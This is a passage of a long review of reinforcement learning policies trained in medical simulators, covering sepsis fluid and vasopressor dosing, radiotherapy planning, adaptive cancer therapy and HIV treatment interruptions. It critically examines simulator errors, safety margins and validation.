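$$k_7\,\text{Vaso} + k_8\,h(\text{SpO}_2) - k_9\,[\text{Lac}]^+ - k_{10}\,\text{Fluid}$$

Lactate rises with the vasopressor dose and with a lack of oxygen (*h*), and falls as the body clears it and as fluid dilutes it. The training program fits the coefficients *k* and the correction together. It then trains another network to calculate the patient's state after any waiting time δ in one step, instead of solving the equations in many small steps. This is a *physics-informed neural network*, meaning that it is trained to match differential equations as well as data. The simulator also adds random noise with variance proportional to δ, so the typical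 random error is twice as large after four hours as after one.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 110 patients and a population model to their pooled data. The individual models follow the recorded courses much more closely. For one patient, the normalised squared error was 0.31 with the individual model and 215 with the population model, where always predicting the average would score about 1. But the individual models seem to have been compared with the same hospital stays they were fitted to, so the close match is calibration rather than validation.

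Each hospital stay also includes only one course of treatment. If doctors gave more fluid each time lactate rose, a model in which the fluid caused the later fall and a model in which the body cleared the lactate on its own can both fit the data, just as two different insulin models fitted the same lunch data.

*MedGym* compares policies that act at fixed intervals with policies that choose when to act next, between half an hour and 36 hours later. The main outcome, which the policies were also trained on, is a version of SOFA, an organ-failure score in which higher is worse. Among policies trained on individual patients' models, flexible timing lowered the average score for all five algorithms, for example from 5.73 to 4.95 for soft actor-critic. But it also worsened the safety measure, the share of time steps with lactate below 4 mmol/L, for all five. For PPO-Lagrangian, that share fell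 from 96.5% to 91.1%.

### A limit that holds between decisions

Lactate can rise above a limit and fall back between blood samples. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers try to prevent this with a policy that chooses, at each decision, both a treatment rule and how long to follow it. They aim to keep lactate below 8.5 mmol/L throughout, with high probability, even though the policy receives observations of the patient at only a limited number of decisions.

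Their solution is to leave a margin. Put in terms of lactate alone, the policy must satisfy

$$\text{lactate now} + \text{largest possible rise before the next decision} \;\le\; 8.5$$

The largest possible rise depends on how long the policy waits. Wang and colleagues bound it by

$$\frac{e^{|\lambda|\delta} - 1}{|\lambda|}\,b \;+\; \gamma\, e^{|\lambda|\delta}\, W$$

where δ is the wait, *b* the initial drift, λ the rate at which changes feed on themselves, *W* a high-probability limit on the accumulated random disturbance, and γ the patient's sensitivity to it. They prove that a policy that respects this margin at every decision also respects the limit in between. For a 5% chance of any breach over eight decisions, the condition may fail with a probability of at most about 0.3% at each one.

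To see how the margin grows, suppose lactate drifts up by 0.2 mmol/L per hour at first, λ is 0.1 per hour and there are no disturbances.

| Wait until the next decision | Largest possible rise | Highest safe lactate now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.44 | 8.06 |
| 4 hours | 0.98 | 7.52 |
| 12 hours | 4.64 | 3.86 |

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced this variable margin with a constant one, because a margin that changed with the wait made training unstable. In the example, a constant margin of 1 mmol/L would allow any lactate up to 7.5. That is enough for a four-hour wait, but over twelve hours lactate could rise from 7.5 to 12.1. The proof still applies if the constant is at least as large as the biggest possible rise from any state over any wait the policy may choose. Wang and colleagues intend their constant to be a conservative bound on that rise, but the theorem does not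 show that it is large enough. A constant margin also removes one reason to check on an unstable patient sooner, since a longer wait no longer requires a lower starting lactate.

They acknowledge that the margin they would estimate from data has another weakness, because it uses only the change between the start and end of each interval. If lactate goes from 6 to 9 and back to 6.5, the recorded change is only 0.5, and the data don't include the breach that the method is meant to prevent.

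The team tested the method on a learned model of one patient from the same hospital database as *MedGym*, with eight decisions per run. The table gives the share of simulated runs that stayed below the lactate limit from hour 20 onwards. Of the four algorithms, only CPO and PCPO train with a safety constraint.

| Algorithm | Equal intervals | Intervals chosen by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.6% | 100% |
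| PCPO | 4.6% | 99.6% |
| Soft actor-critic | 0% | 25.8% |
| TRPO | 0.2% | 3.2% |

In this model, then, a policy needs both a constraint and control over timing. However, the lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L is lenient. Wang and colleagues note that doctors regard lactate above 2 as abnormal and that mortality is significantly higher above 4. Average lactate under the CPO policy was 6.2, so a patient could count as safe by staying under the limit while being dangerously ill throughout.

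The two successful policies also seem to treat the patient very differently. CPO had an "appropriate intensification rate" of 87.6% and PCPO had one of 16.0%, yet their average organ failure scores were almost the same (7.85 and 7.92). If the rate measures what its name suggests, either this patient's recovery depended little on treatment or the model has not learned what the treatment does.

### When a policy profits from the simulator's mistakes

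As with the insulin simulators, training favours policies whose results the simulator overestimates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

*MedGym*'s equations could reward a policy for withholding a treatment that a patient needs. Doctors give vasopressors to raise blood pressure, but blood pressure is not among the model's six measurements. In the physiological part of the model, a vasopressor only raises lactate and lowers urine output. The reward also penalizes the dose twice, once within the organ failure score and once separately. Unless the correction network has learned some benefit from vasopressors, the highest-scoring policy is to withhold them from everyone, including a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Stopping a high dose would immediately lower the organ failure score by about three points, roughly the largest difference that *MedGym* reports between an individual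 and a population policy.

Fluid, by contrast, improves oxygenation, lowers lactate and increases urine output in the same equations, and the reward does not penalize it, although too much fluid can collect in a patient's lungs. Checking which doses the trained policies give would show whether they exploit these gaps.

A larger reward can push a policy further from the data. When Chang and Kuo raised the reward for meeting the extubation criteria from 10 to 100, patients met the criteria faster under several algorithms, but flagged settings became more common and the success rate fell.

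### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

One remedy is to make the policy pay for entering situations that the simulator knows little about. Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced a well-known version in 2020 under the name MOPO, for model-based offline policy optimization. The policy trains on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where *r̂* is the simulated reward, *u* an estimate of the simulator's error for that state and action, and λ the weight of the penalty. To estimate the error, MOPO trains several networks, each of which predicts a range of outcomes as well as an average, and uses the widest range. Other methods use the disagreement between the networks.

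Suppose a simulated patient can receive either a usual dose of fluid, which appears often in the records, or a very large dose, which hardly appears.

| Dose | Simulated reward | Uncertainty | Penalised reward, λ = 1 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Very large | 8.0 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Without the penalty, the policy picks the very large dose and gets a true reward of 3.0. With λ = 1, it picks the usual dose. With λ = 0.5, the penalised reward is 5.95 for the usual dose and 6.7 for the very large dose, so it picks the very large dose again. The choice changes at λ = 0.8, a threshold that cannot be determined from the records.

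Yu and colleagues proved that a policy's penalised score never exceeds its true expected reward if the penalty is always at least as large as the effect of the simulator's error on the estimated reward. But the uncertainty estimate *u* comes from networks trained on the same records. If unrecorded severity of illness distorts a drug's apparent effect, all the networks learn the same wrong effect, so *u* is too small and the penalty is too low.

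A large enough predicted benefit can also outweigh any penalty, which is why subtracting points for hypoglycaemia does not rule it out. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses constraints instead. A guard learns which combinations of patient state and treatment resemble those in the records, and the policy has to keep its simulated treatment courses within those combinations. A second constraint sets physiological limits, because a treatment can be common in the records and still be unsafe.

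The guard covers states as well as doses, which matters when a series of usual doses puts the patient in a rare state. Doctors may often give a litre of fluid in a four-hour period but almost never do so six times in a row. A method that checks only whether each dose is usual may allow the first few litres, and by the sixth the patient is in a condition that few records describe.

*MedGym* tests a simplified guard, based on distance from the centre of the recorded data, combined with conservative Q-learning. Among policies trained on data from individual patients' models, the guarded version stayed closest to the data and had an average organ failure score of 7.6, compared with 8.1 for conservative Q-learning alone and 8.5 for an ordinary deep Q-network. The policy that generated their training data did better than all three, scoring 7.2.

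The source of the guarded version's advantage is unclear. The version's extra term, as printed, is the share of recorded points that lie near the centre. Training cannot change that share, so the term would not affect the policy, and the researchers' program presumably uses a different formula. Distance from the centre is also a crude measure of familiarity. If the records contain one group of mildly ill patients and one of severely ill patients, the centre lies between the groups, where there may be no patients.

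### Training and scoring in the same model

*MedGym* trains and scores each of its individual policies in the same model of one patient. Wang and colleagues do the same with their single patient, as did the GUIDE study with its glucose predictors. The practice is common in work on *digital twins*, models meant to follow one particular person.

Scoring a policy this way can reveal whether training worked, but it cannot detect an error in the model. Suppose the model predicts that a large dose of fluid lowers a patient's lactate by 2 mmol/L, when the dose would actually raise it by 1. Training selects the dose because of the predicted fall. Fifty new simulated runs then show an average fall of about 2, and 5,000 runs show it more precisely. The error of 3 never appears, because no number in the calculation comes from a patient who received that dose. New starting states and random noise do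 not help, because the model applies the same wrong equation to them.

A policy's score changes when it is tested in another model. For the patient whom the population model described badly, the policy trained in the population model drove oxygen saturation down to about 60% in the patient's own model, while the policy trained in the patient's own model kept it above 90%. *MedGym* presents this as evidence for individual treatment, and it does show that one policy may not suit everyone. But only the population policy was tested in a model it had not been trained in. A fairer comparison would score both policies in a third model, fitted to a part of the patient's stay that neither had used. *MedGym* describes the individual policies as an upper bound, because a newly admitted patient has no completed record to fit a model to.

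Chang and Kuo trained their algorithms on records that were not used to build the simulator, so the policies could not adapt to its particular errors during training. But the simulator and the main set of training records came from the same hospital, with the same treatment habits and the same missing variables.

*medDreamer* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on a mix of recorded and simulated courses of sepsis and ventilation. The researchers then judge the policy by off-policy evaluation on recorded patients, so its score draws on real outcomes but is subject to that method's weaknesses.

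An independent check needs data that influenced neither the simulator nor the choice of policy, preferably from another hospital. A second simulator also helps, unless it is another network fitted to the same records. Most of all, the check needs outcomes from patients who received treatments like those the policy recommends, for reasons unrelated to how ill they were.

Randomised trials provide such outcomes even if they did not test a learned policy. The CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, assigned 1,563 American patients with sepsis and low blood pressure either to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more fluid first. Mortality by day 90 was 14.0% with less fluid and 14.9% with more. A team could simulate both groups' treatments and compare the predicted difference in organ failure, lactate or survival with the measured one. If the simulator predicted much better outcomes with more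 fluid, this comparison would reveal an error that simulating more patients could not.

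## Cancer treatment: dose calculation and tumour response

Cancer researchers train policies in two kinds of simulator. In radiotherapy planning, the simulator calculates where in the body the radiation deposits its energy. Physicists can check the result with detectors in a block of plastic, much as Suo and colleagues checked their ventilator controller on a mechanical lung. In scheduling radiation or drugs, the simulator predicts how a tumour will grow and respond, and checking a prediction requires following a patient for months or years.

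### Planning where the radiation goes

A radiotherapy machine aims X-rays at the tumour from many directions, so that the beams overlap there and spare the organs around it. *Human-like intelligent automatic treatment planning of head and neck cancer radiation therapy* puts the number of machine settings in a modern plan in the thousands. Nobody chooses these by hand. A planner enters the dose that the tumour should receive and the doses that nearby organs may receive, gives each goal a weight, and lets the planning software search for suitable settings. In simplified form, the software minimises

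$$w_T \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{tumour}} (D_i - D_{\text{goal}})^2 \;+\; w_O \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{organ}} \max(0,\; D_j - t)^2$$

where *D* is the dose in each small volume of tissue, *t* is a threshold above which the organ's dose starts to count, and the two *w*'s are the weights.

To illustrate the effect of the weights with an invented example, suppose the tumour should receive 80 gray (the unit of absorbed dose), the organ behind it always receives 60% of the tumour's dose, and *t* is 42. The clinic will accept a plan with at least 76 gray in the tumour and at most 46 in the organ. If the tumour's weight is fixed at 1 and the organ's weight is *w*, the software's best tumour dose is (80 + 25.2*w*) / (1 + 0.36*w*).

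| Organ weight | Tumour dose | Organ dose | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4 | 46.4 | No, organ dose too high |
| 2 | 75.8 | 45.5 | No, tumour dose too low |
| 1.5 | 76.5 | 45.9 | Yes |

The software solves the problem perfectly each time, but *Improving Efficiency of Training a Virtual Treatment Planner Network* (2020) describes finding the weights, such as the 1.5 here, as the part of the job that still needs a person. A real plan has many conflicting goals, and its quality depends on the planner's experience and the time available.

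### A virtual treatment planner

A group in Texas set out to automate this search. *Intelligent Inverse Treatment Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares a planner using the software to a person playing a computer game. It starts with cervical cancer brachytherapy, which places the radiation source inside the body, because the calculations are small.

Shen, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Operating a treatment planning system using a deep‐reinforcement learning‐based virtual treatment planner*, moved on to X-ray treatment of prostate cancer. Their program receives the current plan's dose-volume histograms, curves that show what share of the volume of the tumour and each organ gets at least a given dose. The program then changes one of the weights or threshold doses, the software calculates a new plan, and the program receives the new curves. It learns which changes tend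 to raise the plan's quality score, which has a maximum of 9.

Shen and colleagues trained the program on ten patients and tested it on 64 others. The test plans scored 4.97 on average with the initial settings and 8.44 after the program adjusted those settings. The standard deviation between patients fell from 2.02 to 0.48.

The program can learn from ten patients because it can plan each patient's treatment repeatedly from different starting points, working on a scan rather than the patient, and because radiation obeys the same physics in everyone. Ten patients would be far too few to learn insulin dosing from records. A later version splits the decision among three networks. According to *A comprehensive review of machine learning algorithms and their application*, it also learned from ten patients, and its plans for 59 test patients scored 8.76 out of 9.

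Improving on the initial settings is easy, however, so a comparison with human planners is more useful. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2023) made one in *Implementation and evaluation of an intelligent automatic treatment planning robot*. They connected the virtual planner to commercial software and entered a case from a 2016 planning contest, where its score of 142.1 out of 150 would have placed it third (the median was 134.6). They also compared it with the human plans for 36 patients at their own hospital. The program's plans averaged 110.6 and the human plans 110.4 for one technique, and 126.2 and 125.4 for the other. These differences are much smaller than the variation between patients, so the program seems to save labour rather than improve the plans. The comparison may also slightly favour the program, because the hospital's planners were presumably working to their own clinical goals,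 not the contest's scoring rules.

Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of radiotherapy. *Automating proton PBS treatment planning for head and neck cancers* (2024) reports plans that spare organs better than human plans, with equal or better coverage of the tumour. Wang, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Automatic Treatment Planning using Reinforcement Learning for High-dose-rate Prostate Brachytherapy*, use a program to choose where the needles go and how long the radiation source stays at each position. Li, Guo and Guo (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Automated Treatment Planning for a Rotating Gamma System*, use a program to place the shots of radiation in brain tumours and test it on 15 cases kept out of training.

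In *A tandem reinforcement learning framework for localized prostate cancer treatment planning*, Shaffer, Mudireddy and St‐Aubin (2026) let the program set the machine's parameters itself. In Shen and colleagues' design, the program can only specify a different compromise, and a conventional optimiser works out how to achieve it. Shaffer and colleagues want to replace that optimiser, partly because trial and error might find solutions that no existing plan contains. Without the optimiser, however, a strange decision by the program goes straight into the plan.

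### What a check before treatment can catch

A radiotherapy plan sets out the whole dose in advance, so a doctor can check it slice by slice and reject it before it harms anyone, for example if the spinal cord would receive too much. An insulin policy has to act within minutes of a new reading. The physicists who reviewed plans from Gao and colleagues' virtual planner found them satisfactory, and ordinary clinical practice would require the same review for a plan made by a human.

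Physicists can also deliver the plan to a phantom, a block of plastic or water with detectors inside, and compare the readings with the calculated dose. This check is particularly important for a learned planner because, if the program had learned to exploit an error in the dose calculation, its plans would score well in the software but the readings would differ from the calculated dose. No comparable test exists for an error in a simulated patient's response to fluid.

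Both checks rely on the outlines of the tumour and organs that someone drew on the scan, so only a reviewer who questions the outlines themselves can catch a mistake in them. If an outline leaves out a twentieth of the tumour, the plan can still get a full score while the missing part receives too little dose, since the score counts only the dose inside the outline. The phantom contains no tumour, so its readings will still agree with the calculation. Better planning can make the mistake worse, because a program rewarded for sparing healthy tissue learns to make the dose fall off steeply just outside the outline.

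Patients' bodies also change over weeks of treatment, as tumours shrink and people lose weight. This is a bigger problem for protons than for X-rays, because a proton deposits most of its energy just before it stops (the Bragg peak). If five millimetres of tissue in front of the tumour disappear, the protons stop about five millimetres deeper, possibly in an organ the plan was meant to protect. In *Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning in Head-and-Neck Cancer Proton Therapy*, Madondo, Shao and colleagues (2025) therefore train a separate program for each patient to redo the plan when the anatomy has changed. The reward is based on a 150-point score. Faster replanning would mean fewer treatments with an outdated plan, but each new plan needs new outlines of the tumour and organs and another review, and a clinic that replans on the day of treatment has little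 time for either.

### Radiation schedules for simulated tumours

None of these scores indicates whether the tumour will shrink. That depends on biology, and so does the best way to spread the radiation over time. Doctors usually divide it into many small doses so that healthy tissue can recover between them. Yadav and Gupta (2026), in *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, describe several attempts to learn such schedules in simulated tumours, including one to reduce the dose for head and neck cancers. They consider reinforcement learning less mature in oncology than other kinds of machine learning, and say its use in the clinic depends on reliable simulators.

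For one of the four simulators in DTR-Bench, Luo and colleagues used a published model of a cancer that has spread from one site to another. Its 13 equations describe the tumour cells at both sites, several kinds of immune cell, the chemotherapy drug and the cells hit by radiation. At each step the policy chooses a radiation dose of up to 10 gray and a drug dose. It earns more reward the further the tumours shrink below their initial size. It also gains 100 points for eliminating both tumours and loses 100 if either grows beyond 10<sup>11</sup> cells.

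The best learned policy came from C51, an algorithm that predicts the whole range of possible returns, and scored 161 on average. Giving no treatment, giving the maximum and choosing at random all scored −91 or worse. The learned policy did better than maximum treatment probably because radiation and chemotherapy in this model also kill the immune cells that attack the tumour.

However, the reward has no term for damage to the lungs, gut or skin, which is the main reason doctors limit radiation. Unlike the planning programs, which lose points for a high organ dose, this one is penalised only if the harm happens to help the tumour. The biology is also hard to trust. Luo and colleagues took the parameters from both mouse and human data, and their table gives the secondary tumour a growth rate of 5 per day. At that rate, a small secondary tumour would double in size every 3.3 hours if nothing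 held it back. The value may be a misprint, or may make sense only in combination with others, but no patient's scans would support it as it stands.

### Noise, gaps and different patients

DTR-Bench was designed to make such simulators less idealised. Luo and colleagues ran 12 algorithms (nine in the sepsis simulator) in four versions of each simulator. The first was the original, the second varied patients' responses to the drug, the third added measurement noise, and the fourth also removed some of the readings. The table shows the average reward for a few algorithms, with the best of three simple policies (no drug, maximum drug or random doses) for comparison.

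| Simulator | Policy | Original | Varied patients | Plus noise | Plus missing values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | Double deep Q-network | 371 | 170 | 134 | 132 |
| Chemotherapy | Soft actor-critic, fixed list of doses | 114 | 138 | 124 | 132 |
| Chemotherapy | Best simple policy | 62 | 64 | 61 | 61 |
| Radiation and chemotherapy | C51 | 161 | 136 | 140 | 122 |
| Radiation and chemotherapy | TD3 | 63 | 78 | 91 | 108 |
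| Radiation and chemotherapy | Best simple policy | −91 | −91 | −91 | −91 |
| Type 1 diabetes | Soft actor-critic | 171 | −152 | −155 | −153 |
| Type 1 diabetes | Best simple policy | −188 | −183 | −184 | −184 |

In most cases, differences between patients reduced performance more than the noise or the gaps did. For the double deep Q-network in the chemotherapy simulator, these differences halved the average reward and raised its standard deviation from 18 to 375, so some simulated patients must have done very badly. In the diabetes simulator, no algorithm kept a positive score once patients varied.

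An algorithm's performance in the original simulator was also a poor predictor of its performance in the harder versions. The soft actor-critic in the second row ranked tenth of 12 algorithms in the original chemotherapy simulator and first in the hardest version, though its lead there was far too small to mean much.

Luo and colleagues summarise their results as a consistent decrease in performance, but in the simulator with radiation, eight of the 12 algorithms did better with varied patients than with identical ones. TD3 improved at every step. Noise and missing data can't really make treatment easier, so the improvement probably reflects luck in training. Many of the averages in that simulator have standard deviations of 50 points or more, and each average is based on only five training runs.

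Versions of the algorithms that remember earlier readings did not do consistently better either, although memory should help when patients vary. The networks may have been too hard to train for this advantage to show.

Luo and colleagues trained the algorithms under the same conditions in which they tested them, so these results measure how hard it is to learn in a messier simulator, not what happens when a policy trained in a tidy simulator is moved to a messy one. As printed, the chemotherapy model's equation for immune cells makes the drug kill them in proportion to the number of *tumour* cells. It also omits their natural death, although the parameter table lists a rate for it. The code may well be correct, but someone should check it against the original model before drawing medical conclusions.

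### Holding a tumour instead of destroying it

Cancer drugs raise a problem that insulin and propofol do not, because the disease evolves in response to treatment. Doctors have traditionally given the highest dose a patient can tolerate. If some cancer cells resist the drug, this dose kills the sensitive cells that compete with them and leaves the resistant ones free to grow. *Adaptive therapy* pauses the drug while the tumour still contains many sensitive cells, so that they keep competing with the resistant ones for space and nutrients.

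Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Model-Driven Deep Learning Enables Personalized Adaptive Therapy*, describe a pilot trial of adaptive therapy in advanced prostate cancer. Zhang and colleagues gave 17 men the drug abiraterone until their tumour burden had halved, withheld it until the burden returned to its starting level, and repeated the cycle. They tracked the burden mainly through prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood. The men's median time before the cancer progressed was 19.2 months longer than that of similar patients who had earlier received the drug continuously, and they took 46% less of it. These differences are large for such a simple rule, but the trial was small and not randomised, and only four of the 17 men achieved long-term control.

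To look for a better rule, Gallagher and colleagues used a model with two populations, sensitive cells *S* and resistant cells *R*:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r_S S\left(1 - \frac{S+R}{K}\right)(1 - d_D D) - d_S S$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = r_R R\left(1 - \frac{S+R}{K}\right) - d_R R$$

The *r*'s are growth rates, *d<sub>S</sub>* and *d<sub>R</sub>* are natural death rates, and *K* is the largest tumour that the surroundings can support. *D* is 1 when the patient takes the drug and 0 otherwise, and *d<sub>D</sub>* is the strength of the drug's effect. The drug has no effect on resistant cells. The two populations compete through the bracket containing *K*, which slows the growth of both as the tumour gets larger.

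### One per cent of resistant cells

The best schedule depends on the share of resistant cells, which nobody can measure directly. The table shows tumour size under continuous treatment, as a percentage of initial size, for three possible patients. Each tumour starts at 75% of *K*, cells of both kinds grow at a rate of 0.027 per day, and none die naturally. The first two patients have a *d<sub>D</sub>* of 1.5. The third has no resistant cells but responds slightly less to the drug (*d<sub>D</sub>* = 1.47).

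| Day | No resistant cells | 1% resistant cells | No resistant cells, weaker response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| 60 | 76% | 77% | 78% |
| 90 | 63% | 65% | 65% |
| 365 | 3% | 119% | 4% |

For three months, the patients' PSA readings look alike. PSA is only a rough measure of tumour size, so no doctor could use these readings to tell the patients apart. The last two patients would be hard to tell apart even with a nearly perfect measurement.

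A tumour with no resistant cells and one with 1% resistant cells need opposite treatment. Without resistant cells, continuous treatment shrinks the tumour to about one five-thousandth of its size in two years. With 1% resistant cells, continuous treatment fails after 369 days, where failure means 20% growth from the initial size. Using just enough of the drug to hold the tumour at its initial size for as long as possible would delay failure to about day 680. Treatment therefore fails about ten months sooner if a doctor wrongly assumes that there are no resistant cells. If the doctor wrongly assumes that 1% are resistant, the patient is left with a full-sized tumour that continuous treatment could have almost eliminated.

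Statisticians call a parameter *non-identifiable* when different values of it fit the data equally well. Here, the resistant share and the strength of the drug are non-identifiable together, because a slightly larger resistant share looks the same in the data as a slightly weaker drug. Waiting would in principle distinguish them, since the tumour in the patient with resistant cells stops shrinking after about six months, but by then a third of it is resistant.

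Even if a policy trained with one fixed share of resistant cells is exactly right for its virtual patient, it can therefore be badly wrong for a real patient with the same PSA record. The team would have to train, or at least test, the policy on the full range of shares consistent with that record.

### Policies in altered tumours

Gallagher and colleagues' policy chooses between treatment and a pause based only on the tumour's current size, because a clinic would have little other information. For the first virtual patient, they trained and tested the policy on identical tumours, with a decision every day. The cancer progressed after 450 days with continuous treatment, after 662 days with Zhang and colleagues' rule, and after 745 days on average with the learned policy.

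The policy makes its choices partly at random, so the time varied widely between runs with the same patient. In a supplement to an earlier version of the paper, Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues (2023) say that the longest run lasted almost three times as long as the shortest, and that the patient could easily do worse than under the simple rule. The supplement also gives an average gain of more than 200 days, which is inconsistent with the published figure of 83 days. Results improved and varied less when the policy made fewer decisions in training, probably because each decision then had a clearer effect.

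The trained network follows a simple rule of treating when the tumour is above a certain size (83% of its initial size in one example) and pausing when it is below. With a higher threshold, the tumour may outgrow the limit before the next appointment, while a lower one leaves too few sensitive cells to hold back the resistant ones.

This explains which errors in the model matter most. Gallagher and colleagues trained a policy on one patient and then changed the tumour's parameters one pair at a time. The policy still worked well when the share of resistant cells and their growth rate changed. (All these tumours contained some resistant cells, so the tests did not cover whether to aim for a cure.) But it did worse than Zhang and colleagues' rule when natural cell death was slightly lower or the tumour was smaller relative to *K*. Both changes make the tumour grow faster during a pause. In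 the invented example, a month without treatment takes the tumour from 100% to 116% of its initial size. Had it started at 40% of *K* instead of 75%, it would have reached 150%, well past the limit for progression. PSA shows a tumour's size relative to the previous month, not relative to *K*, so the data do not determine this parameter either.

Gallagher and colleagues also tested a trained policy in two models with different equations from the one it was trained in. It delayed progression to 1,506 days in one, against 1,119 with the simple rule, and to 2,841 days in the other, against 2,123. This is better evidence than exists for most treatment policies tested in simulators, because the policy could not have exploited errors found only in its training model. But each test used only a few settings of the model, and in all three models the only harm from a pause in treatment is that the tumour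 grows. They note that a larger tumour may also produce new mutations and spread to other organs, and that none of the models represents where the cells are.

### Fitting the model to patients

To make the virtual patients more realistic, the team used model fits from an earlier Canadian trial of intermittent hormone treatment. Twelve of the men without metastases had progressed in that trial, but only seven of them progressed within 5,000 days in simulation, and the team excluded the other five. In the supplement, the team attributes the mismatch partly to different definitions of progression and partly to the model, which for some patients settles into a stable state that does not match their disease. Excluding these five makes sense for comparing times to progression, but it means that the results describe patients whom the model fits, and a clinic would need some way to recognise the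 others before treating them.

A specialised policy, trained on one of the seven patients, did poorly on some of the others. Training on all seven, a form of domain randomisation, produced a group policy that matched or beat the recorded outcome for each of them, but it was more cautious and helped the original patient less. The group policy also tolerated missed appointments far better: it could cope with average delays of almost a month, whereas delays averaging less than a week cut the specialised policy's time to progression by at least 20%. Another policy, trained on ten invented patients, worked for six of the seven men but failed for the seventh, whose tumour had less natural cell death than any in training.

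Gallagher and colleagues therefore propose personalising the policy. A new patient first goes through one cycle of Zhang and colleagues' rule. The team then fits the model to the patient's PSA readings, retrains a general policy on the fitted model (about 20 minutes on a laptop), and reads the patient's threshold from the retrained policy. The thresholds for the seven men ranged from 73% to 100% of the initial tumour size. For one man, switching to his personal threshold after the first cycle delayed simulated progression by 2.3 years compared with staying on Zhang and colleagues' rule.

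A doctor can understand a threshold, follow it without a computer and overrule it. But the doctor has no equivalent of the phantom to test whether 73% is better than 90% for a particular patient. The 2.3-year figure also comes from a virtual patient simulated with the same equations as the model that the team fits to the readings, so the test covers errors in the model's parameters but not in its equations.

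Later work has tried to make adaptive therapy more practical. In the talk *Evolving Treatment Paradigms*, Gallagher (2025) reported that one initial cycle can reveal the broad dynamics of a person's tumour and that key parameters predict how much the person would gain from adaptive treatment. In *Single-threshold–guided adaptive cancer therapy with partial-cycle treatment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid frequent appointments by keeping a long interval between measurements and giving the drug for only part of it. Both are still studies of models. In 2024, Gallagher and colleagues listed ongoing trials of adaptive therapy in skin, prostate and ovarian cancer, but no trial in which a learned policy set the schedule seems to have reported results. The existing trials could still test the simulators if a team fitted its model to each patient's first cycle and published a forecast of the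 second cycle before that cycle began.

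## HIV treatment interruptions: when the simulator omits an outcome

Adaptive therapy pauses a cancer drug to preserve cells that the drug can still kill. HIV researchers instead began trying pauses because they hoped that letting the virus return briefly would stimulate the immune system, and that after several rounds a patient might control the infection without drugs. They call this on-and-off schedule *structured treatment interruption*. HIV drugs kept many patients alive, but they had serious side effects, and the virus could become resistant to them.

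In 2006, a team used reinforcement learning to find such a schedule for simulated patients. In a large randomised trial reported the same year, people who interrupted treatment under a different rule died more often, and few of the deaths were from the infections typical of AIDS.

### Two stable states

The simulator came from Adams, Banks and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV*. HIV enters cells of the immune system, makes copies of itself inside them and kills them. The model follows six quantities per millilitre of blood: healthy and infected cells of two types, free virus (*V*), and the immune cells that kill infected cells (*E*). The first type of target cell represents CD4 cells, which doctors count to judge how far the disease has progressed. Its equations are

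$$\dot T_1 = \lambda_1 - d_1 T_1 - (1-\varepsilon_1)\,k_1 V T_1, \qquad \dot T_1^* = (1-\varepsilon_1)\,k_1 V T_1 - \delta T_1^* - m_1 E\, T_1^*$$

where *T*₁ stands for healthy cells and *T*₁ with a star for infected ones. The body makes new cells at rate λ₁, the virus infects some of them, and infected cells die by themselves or at the hands of the immune system. The second type, possibly macrophages, follows the same pattern.

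A reverse transcriptase inhibitor prevents a share ε₁ of new infections in the first cell type and a smaller share in the second. A protease inhibitor reduces the amount of virus that infected cells release by a share ε₂. In the simulations, ε₁ is 0.7 and ε₂ is 0.3 when the patient takes the corresponding drug, and each is zero otherwise.

The equation for the killer cells explains why interruptions can work in this model. With *I* for all infected cells, it is

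$$\dot E = 1 + \left(\frac{0.3\,I}{I+100} - \frac{0.25\,I}{I+500} - 0.1\right)E$$

Infected cells stimulate the killer cells to multiply (the first fraction), but a heavy infection also impairs the killer cells (the second), and a tenth of them die each day. The bracket is positive only when there are between about 82 and 1,218 infected cells per millilitre. Below that range the infection stimulates the killer cells too little, and above it the infection impairs them too much. Without drugs, an infected patient can therefore settle into either of two stable states.

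| Per millilitre of blood | "Unhealthy" state | "Healthy" state |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy CD4 cells | 163,573 | 967,839 |
| Infected cells, both types | 11,991 | 82 |
| Virus | 63,919 | 415 |
| Killer cells | 24 | 353,108 |

An untreated simulated patient infected with one virus particle per millilitre ends up in the unhealthy state. To reach the healthy state, treatment must bring the number of infected cells into the range where killer cells multiply, and keep it there for much of the time. The number of killer cells grows by at most 3.1% a day, so increasing it from 24 to 353,108 takes at least nine months.

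Adams and colleagues chose this model partly because it has more than one stable state. They wanted to represent people like the "Berlin Patient", who interrupted treatment twice and then controlled the virus without drugs. But whether a patient has a drug-free healthy state depends heavily on the maximum birth rate of killer cells, which is the 0.3 in the equation. They report that at 0.4 the healthy state is the only stable one. If the rate is 15% below 0.3, the bracket is negative at every level of infection, and no schedule can produce lasting control. Adams and colleagues took most of their parameter values from two earlier modelling papers and marked only four as estimates from human data and two from macaques.

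### Learning when to stop

Adams and colleagues had already found a schedule that moved a simulated patient from the unhealthy to the healthy state, by searching through drug combinations 30 days at a time. Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, wanted to learn a schedule from patient records without using the model's equations. Despite the title, they simulated all their records with the Adams model. They describe that model as validated on clinical data, which is a stronger claim than Adams and colleagues made.

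Every five days, each simulated patient received either of two drugs, both or neither. The first 30 patients received random treatment for 1,000 days. The program learned a policy from their records, and the next 30 patients followed that policy for 85% of decisions and received random treatment for the rest. After ten rounds, the program had 60,000 recorded decisions from 300 patients. With real patients, this would have taken 27 years.

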